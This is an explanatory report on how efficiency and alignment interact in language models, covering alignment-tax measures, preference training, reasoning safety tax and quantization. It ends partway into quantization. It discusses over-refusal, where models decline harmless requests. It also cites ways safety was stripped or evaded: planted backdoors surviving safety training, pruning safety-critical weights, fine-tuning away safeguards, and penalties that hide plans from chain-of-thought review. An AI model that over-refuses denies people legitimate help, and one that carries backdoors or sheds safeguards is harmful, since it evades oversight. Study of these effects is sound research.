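# Efficiency and alignment as interdependent goals in AI development

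## What do efficiency and alignment mean, and how can each affect the other?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developers want it to be efficient, which means doing its tasks with little computation, memory, data or money. They also want it to be aligned, which means doing what people intend and avoiding harm. Work on both aims draws on the same budget and involves changing the same model, so a step that serves one can help or harm the other. Researchers still often list them as separate aims. Meng (2026), in *Towards Aligned and Efficient Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliability and human preferences from the cost of training and deployment.

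### How developers build, adjust and run a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, the developer feeds it a huge body of text split into short units called tokens. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model that has only been pretrained does not yet work as an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions because many documents do the same.

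Post-training turns this raw predictor into something people can use. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, listed the usual steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay circulating by January 2023. Staff collect prompts and write good answers to them, then fine-tune the model on these pairs, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Next they ask people to compare alternative answers, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the main model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Human evaluators test the result, and most steps need some repetition and debugging. Developers have since added long rounds of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. These rounds improve the model's chain of thought, the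 reasoning text it writes before its answer.

Inference means running a trained model. Each token requires a pass through the model's weights, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one, and a large model takes more than a small one. A long chain of thought can take far more computation than the answer that follows it. The developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference compute, the computation behind each use, for as long as people use the model.

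The research group Epoch AI has estimated how three AI companies split their spending. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, are rougher because they come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
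|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (under staff) | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Computation for research and training is the largest expense at all three companies. Inference takes up a larger share of spending at the company with by far the most revenue than at the other two. These accounts do not list alignment separately. Its costs are spread across every heading, including training runs, salaries, payments to human raters, and any safety checks that run alongside the model while customers use it.

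### What counts as efficiency

Efficiency here means getting the same task performance from less computation, memory, data or money, in training or in use. A small model is therefore more efficient than a large one only if it performs the task as well.

Several methods aim to improve efficiency. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 35 at 4 bits, which can let it run on one chip instead of several. Pruning removes some of the weights. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Developers can also fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, or train a reasoning model to reach its answer with a shorter chain of thought.

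All of these change what the model computes, or replace it with a different model. Engineers normally compare the result with a matched baseline, which is the same model without the change, tested in the same way. If the test covers only question answering and code, they don't learn whether the new version still refuses to help someone make a poison.

### The parts of alignment

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend and avoids harm. No single test fully measures it. The most common safety tests send a model harmful requests and record its refusal rate, the share of requests it declines. This rate should be low for harmless requests. A model is over-refusing if, for example, it declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill".

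Separate tests for honesty check whether a model gives its best estimate of the truth, even when the user would rather hear something else (researchers call flattering agreement sycophancy). Fairness tests compare how well a model serves different groups of people and speakers of different languages. They may also check whether it can represent a range of people's values rather than only an average, which is called pluralistic alignment. Ease of oversight is how well the people supervising a model can tell, from its answers, its chain of thought or its internal workings, what it is doing and why.

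A model can improve on one aspect of alignment and get worse on another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published results on how different risks change as models grow, and some risks fall while others rise. The clearest case comes from Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that take both images and text. Between the version with 7 billion weights and the one with 72 billion, the rate of language shortcuts, where the model relies on the wording and neglects the picture, fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Over the same range, the rate of visual sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user despite what the picture shows, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Averaging the two rates into a single alignment score would hide these opposite changes.

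Disagreement can extend beyond test scores to what "alignment" means. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on competing meanings of "AI alignment", distinguishes three concepts that researchers pursue under that name. It argues that a realistic intervention can advance one while directly undermining another, partly because researchers have different threats in mind. It recommends separating the high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions a bad plan. Someone worried about offensive text might welcome the cleaner output, but the penalty could deprive a researcher looking for concealed plans of the best available warning.

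### How each goal acts on the other

Most alignment work requires computation. Safety fine-tuning requires training runs, and red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour, requires thousands of generated answers. Using a model to monitor another model's output adds inference costs. A developer who halves the cost of generating an answer can therefore check every answer with an equally expensive model for the same total cost as before. The developer could instead use the saving to lower prices or fund a larger model.

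How much computation alignment would absorb depends on how its cost grows with the model. Canale treats each risk separately and models the effort needed to hold it at a fixed safety target as

B(N) = a·N^α

where N is the model's size or capability, a is a constant for that risk, and α says how steeply the effort rises. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, alignment takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

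Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The computation needed to correct risky stated dispositions (a model's answers about how it would act) grew with model size with an exponent of 0.48, so a model ten times the size needed about three times the computation. For false answers the exponent was −0.05, meaning the computation barely changed with size. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain for Canale to tell whether the exponent was above or below 1. These results are encouraging for keeping alignment's computing needs manageable, but they come from one low-compute fine-tuning method and from questions with only two possible answers. The local slopes for false answers and dispositions also rose toward 1 at the larger sizes, which is a good reason not to extend the curves to the biggest commercial models.

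In the same pilot, Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without that knowledge failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. Efficient computation is of limited use here unless the developer also uses it to find out what to correct.

Efficiency methods can also affect alignment directly, because they change the model itself. Developers usually do safety training before they compress a model, so compression can undo some of that training. Some evidence suggests that safety may be unusually easy to lose. In one earlier result that Canale cites, researchers removed about 3% of a model's weights, chosen because safety seemed to depend on them. This broke the model's safety but had little effect on its general usefulness. In another, ten harmful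 training examples were enough to remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Both of those results came from people who were trying to do damage, whereas an engineer who prunes a model to save memory is not targeting the safety-critical 3%. Researchers have also located components tied to refusal in particular model families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cautions that this fits the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the end of the model. The risk from ordinary compression is therefore plausible, but experiments are needed to determine how large it is.

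Alignment also affects efficiency. Safety training may reduce a model's ability, and the developer then has to make up for the loss with a larger model or more computation. Monitors and repeated sampling increase the computation needed for every answer. But alignment can also save computation, since a model trained to follow instructions needs less prompting. Leike cites a comparison in which people preferred an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the purely pretrained GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

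### When is a trade-off real?

A developer who says that more safety would cost too much may be describing a real limit or a poor design. The Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, distinguishes the two. In a hypothetical example, four versions of a model have equal scores on ordinary tasks and equal rates of over-refusal.

| Version | Cost per 1,000 answers | Harmful requests refused |
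|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 80% |
| B | $2 | 90% |
| C | $4 | 95% |
| D | $3 | 85% |

A developer using version A must pay another dollar for B to raise the refusal rate by ten points, and a further two dollars for C to raise it by five more. These are true trade-offs, and A, B and C make up the frontier. B dominates version D, meaning that B is both cheaper and safer, so a developer who switches from D to B gives up nothing.

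The frontier covers only the options that people have found so far. If a new training method yields a version E that costs $1 and refuses 92% of harmful requests, E dominates both A and B, and paying an extra dollar for ten more percentage points was necessary only with the earlier methods. Adding a goal can also change the frontier. If D gives fewer false answers than any other version, it belongs on the frontier once honesty counts, because no version beats it on every goal. Much disagreement over whether safety and efficiency conflict comes from differences in which goals people count.

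*SAHOO* (2026), which studies systems that improve themselves over repeated cycles, applies the same idea to capability and alignment. It also summarizes the trade-off in one number, the Capability Alignment Ratio, which divides the gain in quality since the start by the accumulated drift from the original alignment. The ratio is convenient but can mislead when used alone. A gain of 1 point with a drift of 0.1 scores 10, while a gain of 20 points with a drift of 4 scores only 5. Both could lie on the frontier, and which is better depends on how much drift people are willing to accept.

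*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measured frontiers in a Qwen model during training meant to make it express one value, power, less strongly. At six points along each run, the researchers plotted the intended change against the side effects across the system. They tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The two methods produced different frontiers in different regions of the plot. Side effects found with one training method are therefore weak evidence about the side effects the same change must have under another.

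### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the usual name for what developers give up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that the word "tax" can mislead, since developers may give up time, computation or performance as well as money.

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In February 2017 he argued that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a rival that cut every corner, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. He argued by analogy with other engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper to build if it didn't matter whether they exploded, and software needs more review and testing when it has to work the first time in conditions nobody can test beforehand. The analogy makes a delay likely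 but doesn't establish the 50% figure, and Yudkowsky had no pair of aligned and unaligned projects to compare.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, popularised the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement. He counted an AI system as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and he described two responses to what developers lose by insisting on alignment. One is to accept the loss, or "pay the tax". EA Forum's *Alignment tax* mentions persuading individual actors to do this, or coordinating whole groups so that they can. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing kinds with less sacrifice. Much efficiency research helps to reduce the tax, whether or not the researchers think of it that way.

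Christiano's earlier Arbital essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, explains why the size of the gap matters. It calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective as anything else people could build for the task, and safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want. In his simple model, output is proportional to efficiency, and safety is the fraction of that output the user keeps. A perfectly safe system at 90% efficiency therefore gives its user 0.9 units, while a fully efficient system that diverts a fifth of its output to other ends gives 0.8. Christiano thought society had a good chance of coping with a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems but was unlikely to cope with a tenfold one. He concluded that researchers gain more by moving safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency than from 1% to 10%. The thresholds are his judgement, but they explain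 why the later debate is mostly about whether the tax is small or enormous, rather than whether it is exactly zero.

The LessWrong entry describes the best case as "No Tax", in which aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, and the worst as "Max Tax", in which the system loses all of its performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 post on the same forum, objects that alignment could make a system better at its work, which would make "No Tax" a middling result rather than the best one.

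### Three taxes, and a price in computation

Leike's essay distinguishes three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researchers' time, computation, and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

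Leike roughly estimated two of these taxes from his own experience. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in this way to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. He thought most of that expense would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the development tax is proportionally smaller for larger models. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but the team could later produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because developers will need evaluation methods that the old pipeline lacks once models do work that people struggle to judge.

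Researchers usually measure the performance tax on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as

tax = score of the pretrained model − score after safety training

so a fall from 70 to 67 is a tax of three points, and a rise gives a negative tax. The formula leaves out how much safety the three points bought. Two training methods might each cost three points while one leaves a far safer model, and a method that did nothing at all would show a perfect zero. Canale's remedy is to fix the safety target first and then compare what different models lose in reaching it. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

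A three-point drop on a benchmark means little to someone setting a budget. Leike proposed expressing the loss as the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T% more, the alignment tax is T%.

One way to use that computation is to draw several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model has to draw two answers on every task, it uses twice the computation, a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. Its total computation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original, a tax of 30%. Leike gives 40% because he counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have needed one of them anyway. In general, the tax for drawing n answers on a fraction f of tasks is f × (n − 1), assuming that all answers take about the same computation.

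The conversion has two limits. It leaves out the cost of having a person or program pick the best answer. More seriously, it works only if the aligned model can still produce a good answer some of the time. If safety training has made the model refuse a legitimate request every time, extra attempts won't help, and the loss can't be expressed as a finite tax.

Where the tax can be converted into money, efficiency can lower the bill without changing the percentage. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. A 30% tax on that would have been about $800 million. If each answer had cost half as much and use had stayed the same, the tax would still have been 30%, but the bill would have been about $400 million. Whether a developer cares about the percentage or the sum depends largely on its rivals, who also get the cheaper inference.

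### Competitiveness

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, had already compared systems with their rivals in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020). He considers how well a system performs the relevant tasks, how much it costs to build and operate, and how soon it can exist. These correspond only loosely to Leike's taxes, which compare a model with its own unaligned counterpart rather than with competing systems. A laboratory with a long lead could therefore have the best product despite a high alignment tax, and a laboratory with no such tax could still lose to a competitor.

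Kokotajlo mainly argues that which disadvantage is dangerous depends on the kind of competition. In one of his scenarios, a single AI system improves so quickly that whoever builds it first gains control. A project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AI systems gradually take over the world economy over decades, so the date hardly matters and the designs with the best combination of price and performance spread. In a third, powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, and each depends on the quality of its AI advisers, so performance matters much more than price. He offered these scenarios as illustrations and did not claim they were the most likely futures.

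The same alignment method can suit one scenario but not another. Kokotajlo judged that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would take a long time to get right but would add little cost and barely reduce performance, which suits the gradual economy but not the race. He thought iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems to imitate people and then scales them up, might be ready in reasonable time but cost more and perform worse. That would be tolerable in the race, since the first project to get close could probably raise the money to cover the difference. A cheaper way to run an aligned model would be very valuable in the gradual economy but much less so to a project that is 100 days behind.

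## Does aligning a model make it less capable?

Researchers can measure how alignment training affects a model's other abilities. In published experiments, the losses range from almost nothing to more than the entire gain from an earlier stage of training, and some aligned models outperform their baselines. The result depends heavily on the training examples and the abilities tested.

### How preference training erases earlier skills

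The same weights help a language model translate, answer questions and write code, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. Preference training shifts the weights toward answers that the reward model scores highly. If no training prompt asks for a translation, the scores won't reflect any damage to translation. Many small shifts can add up to a serious loss of skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

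Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked how the abilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, changed during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, then repeated the process. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later, so testing only common sense early in training would have shown a gain.

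One remedy is to keep practising the old skills. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this when they built InstructGPT. They mixed ordinary pretraining text into the preference training, so that the algorithm maximised, roughly,

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

The drift term penalises answers that differ greatly from those the original model would have given. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, which provides the missing feedback on its old skills. When the team instead strengthened the drift penalty on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its default, they could not recover the lost scores and the reward dropped sharply.

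The table gives scores on four standard tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better on all four, but the tests use different scales.

| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Same size, preference training only | Same size, pretraining text mixed in | 1.3 billion weights, pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
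| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost capability in the full-size model and barely changed how much people liked the answers. However, the amount of text the team chose doubled the time this stage of training took. Mixing in this text can also bring back undesirable behavior learned from it.

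Model averaging needs no old text. The developer keeps a copy of the weights from before preference training and blends the two versions:

final weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new value. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and several other methods. Averaging gave better combinations of reward and retained skill than nearly all of them. It also beat replaying old text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was up to four times the size of the preference data. That much text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which probably explains why replay left so many skills uncovered.

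Averaging the whole model still gives up some reward, but when the researchers averaged only the early layers, the reward and test scores improved. Their explanation is that early layers hold features that many tasks share, such as representations of words, so blending two versions gives every task more features to use. Because the blending is simple arithmetic on two sets of weights, it reduces the alignment tax with very little computation.

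### InstructGPT as an efficiency gain

The best-known result of the InstructGPT work is the comparison Leike cited, in which people preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, mostly for prompts submitted by OpenAI's customers. Contractors then judged the finished models on prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

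This is an efficiency gain because the computation behind each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the small model can produce a token with less than 1% of the computation GPT-3 needs. Preference training of the largest InstructGPT also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That is under 2%, well below Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% for the whole development effort, which also included people's time. For a developer who wanted to please these customers, alignment was a far better use of resources than building a model a hundred times larger.

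The last column of the table shows that the small model people preferred is far behind GPT-3 on all four tests. The comparison leaves out this gap because people were mostly judging open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. A customer who needs a translation should probably pay for the large model, even though the small one writes better short stories.

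The comparison also changes both model size and training, so it can't measure an alignment tax, which requires a baseline that differs only in alignment training. InstructGPT was also aligned mostly to be helpful. It usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and when told to be biased, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests.

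### Do larger models pay less?

An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggested that the tax shrinks as models grow. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used sample conversations instead of preference training for this test. They put 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request to show a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They then ran two Python programming tests with and without this text. Small models did markedly worse with it, apparently because it confused them, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better with it than without it.

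On a third test, Lambada, the prompt caused a small loss at every model size, with no clear trend. Changing the question format moved the scores much more than the prompt did, which is a reason to distrust any measured loss of a point or two.

A prompt can't cause forgetting because it changes no weights, but Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still make a model less capable. The InstructGPT results support that warning. With preference training alone, the 175-billion-weight model lost more points than the 1.3-billion-weight model on all four tests in the table. In translation, it lost about 13 points, while the smaller model lost about 10. The larger model had more skill to lose, and its size didn't prevent the loss.

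The long prompt also adds to inference compute, as safety filters do, because the model processes it with each request. The Anthropic team avoided this extra compute with context distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would with the prompt. Raters noticed a slight loss of quality and chose the version with the full prompt about 53% of the time.

### Safety training and lost reasoning

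The largest recent capability losses come from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, DirectRefusal, every refusal followed the same short thought. In the other, which used examples from the SafeChain dataset, each refusal followed a long chain of thought. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

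| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also erased the entire gain from reasoning training and some of the ability the model had before that training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points but left almost a third of the harmful answers.

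These figures show that careless safety training can greatly reduce a model's capability, but they are weaker evidence that making a model safe has to do so. DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse harmful requests and to think briefly, and a model that thinks briefly will do badly at competition mathematics whether or not it refuses harmful requests. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would separate the two causes. The seven-point loss from SafeChain is also less precise than it looks, since the ten-point fall on AIME 2024 amounts to three of its 30 problems.

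Results for two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model suggest that the choice of training examples affects how much capability is lost. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the text resembles what the model would have written itself. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

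Training on DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and training on SafeChain took about fifteen. Choosing DirectRefusal for its shorter examples would save about five minutes but waste far more computation if it meant repeating the reasoning training.

Researchers have since tried to keep the safety gains without losing capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning and updates only the others when training the model to refuse. Another method, *SAVeR²* (2026), first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

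There is some disagreement over whether a complete fix is possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. It also defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause, which rules out a complete fix by definition. The definition in *SAVeR²* is more useful because it counts only a measured fall in reasoning, which allows for a tax of zero.

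### Turning alignment up and down

Most studies compare one aligned model with one baseline. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a dial. They copied a model's first layer and trained only the copy, using UltraFeedback, a set of preference data in which the judgements come from an AI system. When the model runs, it processes each request through both the original layer and the trained copy, and then blends the two sets of scores for the next token:

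blended scores = λ × aligned scores + (1 − λ) × original scores

At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before preference training, and at λ = 1 it behaves as it did after. Values above 1 move it further in the same direction than training did. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

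| Strength (λ) | Qwen mathematics | Qwen truthfulness | Llama mathematics | Llama truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

Qwen gained 4.7 points in truthfulness but lost 16.7 in mathematics. Llama gained more truthfulness and lost only 2.3 points in mathematics, and up to λ = 1 it improved at both. The method and preference data were the same for both models, so the loss in capability also depends on the model. Qwen also started with far more mathematical skill, so it again had more to lose.

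The 16.7-point loss overstates what ordinary preference training would cause, because it was measured at twice the trained strength. At λ = 1, the trained strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points. Raising λ from 1.5 to 2 lowered its mathematics score by another 3.5 points, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, where another model judges which answers people would prefer, also fell slightly, from 50.8% to 50.3%.

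Qwen got worse at the second turn of a conversation as λ rose, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to their preference data containing only single-turn exchanges. After they trained a Qwen model further on longer conversations, its second-turn performance fell much less. The dial also doubles the memory the model needs to keep track of a conversation, because it blends two paths.

### When pushing one value moves others

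A model can keep all its mathematical skill and still change in unintended ways. *Value Alignment Tax*, discussed earlier, also examines what happens when a few examples in the prompt steer a model toward or away from one value. The researchers wrote 29,568 test items, each combining a social scene with an action that supports or violates one of ten basic human values, such as security, power or tradition. Four models rated the actions before and after steering. The researchers then calculated how strongly the changes in each pair of values correlated across scenes.

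Two models could move similarly far toward a target value with different amounts of joint movement among their values. When given two examples favouring security, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved 0.08 toward it with a system-wide tax of 0.11, while GPT-4o-mini moved 0.07 with a tax of 0.15. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most entangled with the others.

The effect looks modest, however. The tax is the sum of all squared correlations, divided by ten (the number of values) and then square-rooted. Each value correlates perfectly with itself, which alone would bring the tax to 1, so the reported scores of 0.09 to 0.15 make sense only if the calculation excludes these self-correlations. If so, the typical correlation between two different values is 0.03 to 0.05.

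The measure also doesn't distinguish good side effects from bad ones. If steering a model toward security also made it kinder in the same scenes, the kindness would count as tax, because the researchers treat any unplanned change that accompanies the intended one as a loss of precision. That is reasonable for a developer who wants predictable control, but a tax measured this way doesn't mean the model has become worse at anything.

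### Does the tax vanish in wider models?

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) makes the bolder claim that the alignment tax is an artefact of narrow models, where width is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. Amin collected scores for 63 pretrained models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models did better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA, and the correlation between the two scores was −0.989. Among larger models from several other families, the two scores rose together. When Amin divided both scores by each model's width, the Pythia correlation became +0.963, and the correlations in four other families also switched from negative to positive.

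Dividing by width can produce this result by itself. Suppose three models have widths of 1, 2 and 4 units, reasoning scores of 30, 40 and 50, and truthfulness scores of 40, 35 and 30. The correlation between reasoning and truthfulness is −1. Dividing by width changes the reasoning scores to 30, 20 and 12.5 and the truthfulness scores to 40, 17.5 and 7.5. The correlation becomes +0.99, even though the widest model is still the least truthful. Pythia's width grows tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, far more than either test score, so differences in width outweigh differences in the scores.

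Amin acknowledges this problem and offers separate evidence from inside the models. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the internal patterns for reasoning and truthfulness were less similar after the final output step than before it (0.639 against 0.725), and a wider output step raised the similarity to 0.805. This kind of test is better because it doesn't involve dividing by width. But in the 410-million-weight model, where the conflict between the two scores should be clear, the output step made the patterns more similar, so a bottleneck at that step can't explain the conflict in that model.

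The main comparison is between pretrained models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how alignment changes a given model. TruthfulQA's designers also chose questions on which larger models would do worse, as Askell and colleagues note, so the test's design accounts for some of the opposition between size and truthfulness.

Amin's case that training choices matter is stronger. An internal measure of how well reasoning and truthfulness fit together was 0.025 in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 in its successor, Qwen3, at a similar size. Amin attributes the increase to better training data but concedes that other parts of the training recipe changed too.

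### When is a lost ability a cost?

A developer can lower a model's score on purpose, though all these measurements would count the drop as a loss. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

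The alignment tax is 9.5 points by the usual formula. But Moonshot meant to lower this score, and a larger drop would have been a greater success. The previous model had scored 33%, so most of the hacking ability gained since then remained. A security firm that attacks its clients' systems with their permission would see the drop as a loss, because it had a legitimate use for that ability.

If removing an ability also makes the model worse at repairing vulnerable code or at ordinary programming, those losses are part of the alignment tax. Developers could avoid some confusion by deciding before training which abilities they want to remove and which they want to protect, then reporting the two separately.

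The same ambiguity affects refusals. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a harmful request is for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. A model that declines it scores as safer on their measure, but many people learning Spanish would call that over-refusal. Some of the measured safety in such experiments may therefore be a further loss of usefulness that the researchers have counted as a benefit.

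### The case for negative taxes

Alignment can also make a model more capable, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A summary without inventions is both more honest and more useful. Other examples are the gains in programming from Anthropic's prompt and in mathematics from Llama's preference training.

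Sceptics can reply that this conclusion comes too easily. A pretrained model does little of what anyone asks, so almost any training in following instructions will improve it, and calling that training "alignment" guarantees a negative tax. This objection is strong against broad claims. In these studies, the clearest gains come from teaching models to be helpful and accurate, while the worst losses come from teaching them to refuse. Customers will pay for accuracy but may never notice that a model would have refused to help someone plan a poisoning. A developer can therefore gain capability from the first kind of training and still be tempted to spend less on the second.

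Still, the objection doesn't refute Llama's result, because the baseline had already learned to hold a conversation before preference training improved both its mathematics and its truthfulness. At twice the trained strength, however, the model's mathematics was worse than the baseline's. A developer who finds that alignment improves capability at one setting needs to measure again before increasing the strength.

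## Does compressing a trained model weaken its safety?

Compressing a model after safety training can undo some of that training. People who run open models on laptops often download a compressed copy that someone else made. In published tests, some such copies showed almost no change in refusals, while others lost most of them.

### How quantization changes a weight

Suppose a model's weights lie between −1 and 1 and an engineer wants to store each one in 4 bits. Four bits can represent 16 values, which are 2/15 (about 0.133) apart when spaced evenly from −1 to 1. A weight of 0.30 falls between two of these values, 0.200 and 0.333. It is closer to 0.333, so the computer stores that, an error of 0.033. With 8 bits there are 256 values, spaced 2/255 (about 0.008) apart, and the same weight is stored as 0.302.

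Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the general rule as

stored value = s × round((w − z) / s) + z

where w is the original weight, s is the step and z is the grid's starting point. In the example, (0.30 + 1) ÷ (2/15) is 9.75, which rounds to 10, and ten steps up from −1 is 0.333.

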